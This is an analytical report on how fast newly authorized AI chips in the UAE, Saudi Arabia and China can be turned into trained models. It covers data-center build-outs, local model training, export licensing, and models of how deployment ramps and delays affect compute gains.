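Unlike the Chinese companies waiting for H200s, which have experienced model developers but too few chips, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have money and energy but few people who have trained a large model. Both countries lost unrestricted access to advanced chips in 2023 and began to regain access in 2025, so their experience offers some evidence on whether putting new chips to use depends more on electricity or on experienced developers.

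### From the license requirement to the first deliveries

In August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that it needed licenses to sell its best chips to some countries in the Middle East. The October 2023 US export rule applied the requirement to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because US officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China. Microsoft was one of the few companies to get licenses in this period. It built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and in September 2025 it got permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, these have the peak speed of about 26,000 H100s.

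Access widened with President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, when the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work. In return for Nvidia chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers.

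Licenses took months longer. According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, Nvidia's chief executive was frustrated that deliveries had to wait until the UAE settled its investment commitments. On 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), the United States authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements that officials were still discussing with the companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

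The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026. He did not name the buyer. Microsoft already had Nvidia chips in the country, so he probably meant the first delivery under the new agreement.

| Date | Event | Time from authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | The US and UAE announce the campus | 188 days before |
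| 9 June 2025 | Workers start clearing land for the first buildings | 163 days before |
| 19 November 2025 | The US authorizes sales to G42 and Humain | — |
| 8 May 2026 | The UAE announces its first delivery | 170 days after |
| 2 September 2026 | Chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival, reported in use at Humain | 287 days after |
| December 2026 | First 200 megawatts due in Abu Dhabi | about 380 to 410 days after |

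The first delivery came a year after the agreement, with the authorization about halfway between. The delay after the authorization may reflect the unsettled security requirements, Nvidia's order backlog or the lack of a finished building for the chips.

### The first 200 megawatts

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that Reuters puts at $30 billion. Analysts at TrendForce, cited by Gulf Today (2025), estimate that a server with 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts, so the initial 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. G42's authorization covers only 35,000, which would need

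35,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 68,000 kW, or 68 MW

or about a third of the first phase. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) says that G42 has the chips it needs for that phase. This is hard to square with TrendForce's figure unless another company supplies the rest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* offers a possible explanation, since it interprets reported agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 chips a year.

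The opening date has slipped a little. The website UAE Preferred gave it as the third quarter of 2026, but by June the target was the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as due that year. Epoch AI projected 1 December, about 18 months after land clearing began, but its latest satellite image was a year old. Epoch AI also noted that a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, was more than a year late.

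If the site opens in December and the chips delivered in May were meant for it, they will have arrived about seven months before the building was ready. The UAE shortened the wait by starting construction five months before it had the authorization.

War has added a risk that American and Chinese sites have not faced. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a map of the Stargate site. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the first phase is expected to continue with extra protection, and the rest of the 5 gigawatts will probably go to several sites around the country, some underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Spreading out the chips would make them harder to destroy, but it would also complicate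 using them together in one training run.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain started campuses in Riyadh and Dammam in 2025, each with about 100 megawatts of initial capacity. A larger campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is planned for 1.5 gigawatts, but work on its first 100 megawatts began only around September 2026, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain already has some AMD chips serving customers, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 megawatts more from 2027.

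Humain also plans to add about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs. Installation of the first 6,000 is due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, about a year after the authorization. The other 21,000, from Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, should follow in mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). In November 2025, Humain announced a plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years.

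### Who gets the computing

Most of the capacity with a known user will go to foreign companies:

| Capacity | Main user | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW, Stargate UAE | OpenAI | due December 2026 |
| 50 MW, Humain's Vera Rubin chips | unnamed US company | due June 2027 |
| 20 MW, Humain's Vera Rubin chips | customers of Humain's cloud | due July or August 2027 |
| 14 MW, Humain's Blackwell chips | not announced | from late 2026 |
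| 100 MW, Oxagon | Nebius, for up to half | under construction |

G42 (2025) says it is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI. The American customer's share of Humain's chips comes from The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), and the contracts were not yet final. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has a preliminary agreement for Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. If these plans go ahead, foreign companies will take up to 300 of the 384 megawatts in the table, or 78%.

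Some of that computing will still serve local users. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for customers there, and *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025) mentions fast inference as one purpose of the new cluster. G42 told Semafor that its 35,000 chips would process data for large cloud companies, developers of AI agents, and energy and health care customers. Its chief executive also describes AI services as a possible export, according to *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026). All of these uses can earn money without anyone in the Gulf training a frontier model.

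The tenant also determines how quickly the chips can be used for a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI's Texas campus had at the end of 2025. OpenAI already has the code and training recipe for a cluster that size, so it could start a frontier-scale run there soon after the chips were working. No one could tell from the resulting GPT model that it had been trained in Abu Dhabi.

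### What local developers have trained

Two institutions in Abu Dhabi have trained large models from scratch: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research center, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Humain's main model is ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that a Saudi government agency first developed. The training compute below uses the usual six operations per parameter per token:

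| Model and developer | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Falcon-H1, TII | May 2025 | 34 billion | up to 18 trillion | up to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| ALLaM 34B, Humain | August 2025 | 34 billion | — | — |
| K2-V2, MBZUAI | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

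K2-V2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, was trained with about a hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. In the 27 months between Falcon 180B and K2-V2, the compute used in the largest local training run grew by a third. If it had grown fivefold a year, it would have become 37 times as large.

Falcon 180B used slightly more compute than DeepSeek-V3, which came out 15 months later, but only DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models of its time. Better algorithms explain some of the difference, since a threefold yearly improvement compounds to about fourfold over 15 months, but DeepSeek's engineers developed many of V3's improvements themselves.

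K2-V2 is a more encouraging result. MBZUAI reported that it outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which was 15 months older and was trained with about 50% more compute. Abu Dhabi therefore has people who can train a good model of moderate size, but nobody there has yet shown they can run a training program ten or a hundred times larger.

### Power or people

The case for power as the main limit is strongest in Saudi Arabia. On 8 November 2026, Humain signed two agreements to borrow from a state infrastructure fund, with up to $293 million for GPUs that will use about 25 megawatts and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) concludes that the country is short of power connections that arrive on time. In the UAE, the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country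 uses now, as Zanon (2026) notes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

But a local developer needs far less than a gigawatt for its next model. With GB300s that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, 35% utilization and TrendForce's power figure, a 90-day run would need:

| Training run | GB300 chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| As large as K2-V2 | 750 | 1.5 MW |
| Ten times as large | 7,500 | 15 MW |
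| As large as Grok 4 | 74,000 | 144 MW |

The training run in the middle row would be a huge step for MBZUAI or TII, but it would need less power than the 25 megawatts of GPUs covered by Humain's loan. Only the run in the last row would use most of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

Local developers don't need chips in the Gulf. TII trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. At $2 per H100-hour, a run ten times the size of K2-V2 would cost about $80 million. If the final run used the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI or MiniMax, the whole program would cost roughly $350 million to $830 million. That is a lot for a university but at most 3% of the price of Stargate UAE. A shortage of money, power or export licenses therefore can't fully explain why local models stayed so small.

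Staff experience and the state of their existing model programs probably limit local developers more, at least until they attempt a frontier-scale run. A larger run requires tested training recipes, data, software and people who have dealt with failures on thousands of chips. Microsoft's staffing gives some idea of the local supply of such people. In 2025 it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, nearly 100 of them engineers, and it described their work as developing products and supporting customers. Its small research lab in Abu Dhabi includes specialists in large models, but they work on humanitarian projects, including models for African languages.

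The evidence has a serious weakness, because developers may have trained small models by choice. TII moved from Falcon 180B to models that run on cheaper hardware, and a government that can buy access to GPT may see little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a weaker competitor. The period of slow growth also coincides with the American license requirement. Developers could rent chips abroad, but they may have been reluctant to plan a long program around chips that the American government could take away. A better test will come if G42 or Humain reserves several thousand of its own chips for local training.

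### Hiring and fine-tuning

A rich country can recruit the people it lacks. The best evidence that this works quickly is xAI, which started in 2023 with about a dozen researchers, many from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and released Grok 4 two years later. But xAI recruited in California, where many such people already lived, and offered them shares in a company that might become very valuable.

The Gulf has a mixed record of recruiting and keeping AI developers. Several of the main developers of TII's Falcon came from LightOn, a French AI company, but three of them left in 2023 to found a startup, Adaptive ML. MBZUAI has since opened research labs in Paris and Silicon Valley, where it can hire people who don't want to move to Abu Dhabi. K2-V2 came out about seven months after the Silicon Valley lab opened.

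Fine-tuning is faster and needs fewer people than training a model from scratch. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and training it with reinforcement learning. They said it matched much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed this, finding that some test problems overlapped with the training data and that the comparisons favored K2 Think. The model shows that a Gulf team can fine-tune a reasoning model, but it is weak evidence that the team caught up with the leading developers.

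Fine-tuning also leaves a developer dependent on whoever trained the base model. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which is a political problem for a country that got its chips by promising to cut AI ties with China. MBZUAI solved this problem in January 2026 by moving the second version of K2 Think to its own base model, K2-V2, but K2-V2 was trained with half the compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro. G42 could repeat K2-V2's pre-training on its 35,000 chips in under two days.

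## The cases compared, and how far delay spreads out a jump

The obstacle to turning new chips into models was import approval in Hong Kong, electricity in Memphis, software when DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's chips, and probably an unfinished building in Abu Dhabi. The table compares how long it took to start training on the chips and how long training and release then took. For DeepSeek-V3, the wait runs from the chips' estimated delivery to the start of the final run, although DeepSeek used them for other work in between. Meta and Ant Group are missing because neither has published when its chips arrived.

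| Case | Chips | Delivery to first training | First training to release | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | 100,000 H100s | 19 days, probably for one hall | about 6 months | power |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | over 100,000 GPUs | not published | 8 to 11 months from working chips | unknown |
| Imbue, 70-billion-parameter model | 4,088 H100s | a few months in total | included in the total | network and server faults |
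| DeepSeek, V3 | 2,048 H800s | 12 to 19 months | about 2 months | probably training methods |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 512 H800s, already running | none | RL took 12 days | a good base model |
| DeepSeek, R2 on Huawei chips | unknown | not published | never finished | software and unstable hardware |
| Stargate UAE | undisclosed number, from May 2026 | about 7 months if it opens in December | — | building |
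| ByteDance and Tencent | about 10,000 H200s each | not published | no known model yet | import quota |
| Stockpile in Hong Kong | about 600,000 H200s | not started | — | import approval |

Once the main run had begun, DeepSeek needed about two months to release V3, and xAI about six to release Grok 3. The wait before training varied much more, from 19 days to over a year. The developers also had different amounts of control over that wait. xAI could pay for turbines when the grid was too slow, but ByteDance has to wait for its imports to be approved. The table probably makes the process look faster than it usually is, because companies publicize quick builds and successful runs more readily than slow or failed ones.

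### Delays and ramps

Suppose *N* chips enter service evenly over *R* months. On average, half of them are working during that period, so it supplies *N* × *R*/2 chip-months (a chip-month is one chip working for one month). After that, all *N* chips work. The total after *t* months, once the ramp is over, is

*N* × *R*/2 + *N* × (*t* − *R*) = *N* × (*t* − *R*/2)

A nine-month ramp loses as much computing as leaving the whole fleet switched off for four and a half months, which is the average wait per chip. Any schedule with the same average wait loses the same amount, such as starting half of the chips on the first day and the other half nine months later.

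A delay is different, because no chips work at first and then all of them start together. The table gives the computing done so far, measured in months of work by the whole fleet:

| Months since delivery | No delay | 4.5-month delay | 9-month ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

From the ninth month on, a delay and a ramp have set a company back by the same amount. Before then, a delay only moves the jump to a later date, since the company still goes from nothing to full speed in a day, while a ramp flattens the jump because the company speeds up a little every month.

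The loss also matters less over time. A nine-month ramp loses 37.5% of the possible computing in the first year but only 19% over two years. Competitors keep growing during the ramp, however. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow about 1.8-fold in four and a half months, the full-capacity computing time lost to the ramp.

### How one long run hides a ramp

Outsiders mostly see a company's models, which come out only after training finishes. If a company with a nine-month ramp trains a new model every three months, the three models get 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 fleet-months of computing. If it instead trains one model throughout the ramp, adding chips as they arrive, that model gets all 4.5 fleet-months.

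The same deliveries can therefore produce either three steadily better models or, after nine months without a release, one model trained with nine times the compute of the first of those three. Spending the first months on experiments similarly leads to a gap and then a large jump, while RL on an existing model gives the public something to see early.

A country's progress is usually smoother than a single company's, because companies get their chips and finish their runs at different times. But the country's best model may come from whichever company uses the most chips in one run, so an unequal distribution of chips can bring back the sudden jump.

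### Three timelines for 200,000 H200s

The following timelines use the same company and training run and change only how the chips enter service. They assume that:

- One company gets all 200,000 H200s. This is generous, since the ceiling reported in July was for all Chinese companies together.
- The company has a tested recipe, prepared data and working Nvidia code.
- It can use all its chips for one run, either at a single site or at several with fast links. They need about 284 megawatts of IT power, or 340 with cooling.
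- Pre-training uses as much compute as 200,000 chips supply in 90 days at 35% utilization. That is 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4.
- RL and final tests take another 42 days.

In the first timeline, the company already has powered, cooled halls. The first chips are working on day 30, and the number of working chips rises evenly to 200,000 on day 90. In the second, construction starts on the day the chips arrive. The first hall opens after 18 months, the rest open evenly over the next six months, and the main run doesn't start until the last one is open.

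In the third case, the company has enough powered space but receives only 10,000 chips a month, and each chip starts work 30 days after it arrives. The company begins the main run when 70,000 chips are working and adds the others as they start work. Six months later, 130,000 are working. The company has used an average of 100,000 chips, which do as much work in six months as 200,000 do in three.

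| Milestone | Powered halls | Halls to build | 10,000 chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chips working | day 30 | day 540 | day 30 |
| Main run starts | day 90 | day 720 | day 240 |
| Pre-training ends | day 180 | day 810 | day 420 |
| Release | day 222 | day 852 | day 462 |
| All 200,000 chips working | day 90 | day 720 | day 630 |
| Release if deliveries start on 1 January 2027 | August 2027 | May 2029 | April 2028 |
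| Share of possible chip time used in the first 720 days | 92% | 13% | 54% |

If the company has to build the halls, the jump comes later but is spread out very little. The company gets nothing from the chips for 18 months and then a great deal within a year. Under the monthly quota, the gains build gradually, and the company could release an RL-improved version of an older model around day 72, using only its first 10,000 chips. If powered halls are already available, the jump is barely spread out.

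If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 2.7 times as large as on day 0 when the company with powered halls released its model, 8 times as large when the one with a quota did, and 43 times as large when the one that had to build did. A model that would have matched the leaders on day 0 could therefore be far behind them when it came out.

All three dates depend heavily on the assumptions. xAI took at least 195 days from its first rack to its 200,000th chip. At that pace, the company with powered halls would release its model about three and a half months later than the table shows. A company that found an old factory and matched xAI's 214 days of building work for 200,000 chips could release a model after 346 days instead of the table's 852.

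The quota could also be much tighter, as deliveries so far suggest. At one batch of 10,000 chips every three months, the company would need nearly three years to release the same model.

### The case for an early effect

Just before the H200 decision, Khan and colleagues published a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They expected the chip to remain useful for frontier training throughout 2026 and perhaps well beyond. As evidence, they noted that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. Khan later called the approvals a potential "lifeline" for Chinese companies, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

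*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, puts the January rule's export limit at about 890,000 chips. It estimates that exports at that limit would increase China's total AI processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. It also calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2 had in March 2026.

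The largest number comes from Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers exports of 3 million H200s to China in 2026. China would then acquire more computing power that year than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. He calls this a boost of two to three years and expects it to help DeepSeek and others catch up with American models much faster.

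Chinese developers' experience makes an early effect more plausible. They have working code for Nvidia chips and a backlog of experiments, so they could use new chips productively even before starting a large run.

### The case for a slow effect

Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected "a trickle, not a flood". His *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (2025) noted that four US government departments have a say in each license and that the first approvals for the Gulf took six months. He also expected Beijing to ask buyers why Huawei's chips wouldn't do, which would take more time.

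*China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Beijing requires companies to explain how many H200s they need and why. It adds that 200,000 H200s is not a large number, since a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) see the limited approvals as temporary relief for frontier training while Chinese chipmakers develop better products.

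China's caution stems partly from the sudden halt to H20 sales in 2025. Wang and Delach find in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that influential Chinese commentators fear the same could happen with the H200. Some also worry that buying it would tie another generation of software to CUDA.

The first year went much as Phillips-Robins predicted. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That total includes a comparable chip from AMD and is close to IAPS's estimate of the limit. Few of the approved chips reached the mainland. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

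On 17 November, Nvidia said it would stop shipping China its licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It is unclear whether the decision affects the chips already in Hong Kong.

Sales figures suggest that Nvidia might still own the chips. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from these products in China in the quarter it had just reported. An IFP analysis cites a reported price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese buyers. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $16.2 billion. Either Nvidia had not sold most of the stockpile by the end of the quarter, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. If Nvidia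 still owns the chips, Beijing's approval alone won't be enough to move them.

### Where the forecasts disagree

The number of chips explains much of the disagreement. McGuire's figure of 3 million is 15 times the 200,000 that Beijing was reportedly considering. His forecast and IAPS's are conditional on large exports, so a year of small ones doesn't refute them, though it does show that American approval is a poor predictor of deliveries.

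The cases also differ in how many chips one company could use together. McGuire splits his 3 million equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, and considers it possible for each to put its 750,000 in one data center. Such a site would need nearly 1.1 gigawatts of IT power. Training is easiest in one place, as McGuire says, but a site of that size takes about two years to build. Beijing's batches of 10,000 are also much smaller than the quantities in his scenario.

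The forecasters also measure different things. McGuire's two to three years refers to when China would acquire computing power, not to when a model would come out. Comparisons with American sites go out of date quickly. In March, 280,000 H200s would have matched Colossus 2, but by December they would have had less than a fifth of its capacity.

Finally, new chips may replace others. Phillips-Robins expects that if sales stay in the low hundreds of thousands, many H200s will replace chips that Chinese developers would have smuggled or rented. If 200,000 H200s replaced 150,000 similar chips, the net gain would be only 50,000. But under the November restrictions on renting, companies may lose rented chips whether or not they get H200s. In that case, the H200s would mainly offset the lost computing power rather than cause a jump.

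Experienced labs can probably turn H200s into better models within months if they have the chips and the power. The evidence so far supports the skeptics about when the chips will arrive, but so few have arrived that there is little evidence about how fast the labs would use them.

### What could shorten the wait

A company can build a data hall before it has permission to import chips. Chinese companies have known since December 2025 that they might get H200s. A company that started building then, and worked as fast as Huawei did on its first building at Horinger, would have a hall running around August 2027. If its chips arrived in January 2027, they would wait about eight months for the hall, instead of the 18 months in the timeline. The long dispute over imports may therefore have overlapped with construction time that companies needed anyway.

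A company that keeps a data hall empty risks a lot of money on a decision by the Chinese government, but it can reduce the risk by designing the hall for both Nvidia and Chinese chips. State-funded data centers are less useful as reserve space because they are not allowed to use foreign AI chips.

Replacing old chips avoids construction. An H200 needs about as much power as a Huawei 910C, so a hall with 10,000 910Cs could power 10,000 H200s instead and gain about a third in peak speed. Replacing H20s would bring a larger gain because an H200 is about six times as fast. Even if each H200 needed twice as much power, the hall's speed would triple. The company would still have to change servers and perhaps cooling, and it would lose the old chips' computing power unless it could move them elsewhere.

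A company can also free Nvidia chips it already runs by moving inference to Chinese chips, as Beijing wants. Suppose it has 100,000 Nvidia chips and uses half for inference. Moving half of that inference would free 25,000 Nvidia chips for training without importing any more. Using Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's rough ratios for inference, the company would need 30,000 to 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips to replace them. The Huawei chips would also need power and space, but they could go in smaller data centers. The freed Nvidia chips would be most useful if they were in one place with a fast network.

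AI-assisted engineering would probably help most with software. It could help a company convert code for Huawei chips or find faults in a new cluster. It would help less at an experienced company with H200s and powered data halls, because its software already works. If AI tools helped such a company raise utilization from 35% to 40%, a 90-day run would take 79 days. AI tools can't remove the need for an import license, and they don't make electrical transformers arrive much sooner.

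### How chips age in storage

An unused H200 becomes less useful for frontier training as frontier models improve, even though its speed doesn't change. Nvidia launched the chip in March 2024, so four years of frontier use would end around March 2028. If deliveries began in January 2027, the company with powered halls could start its main run in April 2027, with almost a year of that period left. The company with a monthly quota would finish pre-training just before the period ended, and its last 70,000 chips would come into use too late. The company that had to build would not begin the run until December 2028.

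Khan and colleagues expect future chips to be used at the frontier for less time, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year instead of every two or three. Four years is therefore a generous allowance if American companies replace their chips faster.

Chinese companies may use the H200 for longer, since they have fewer alternatives. IFP finds that demand for new H200s in the wider market has fallen since early 2025, although owners still make full use of those already installed, but in mainland China prices have risen sharply. The chip's value to Chinese companies depends largely on what Huawei can supply. McGuire expected Huawei to release its first chip better than the H200, the Ascend 960, at the end of 2027. Under Huawei's newer schedule, the training version could be on the market in early 2027. If Huawei can supply only a small number, there would still be plenty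 of demand for old H200s, but they lose some of their advantage with each month in storage.
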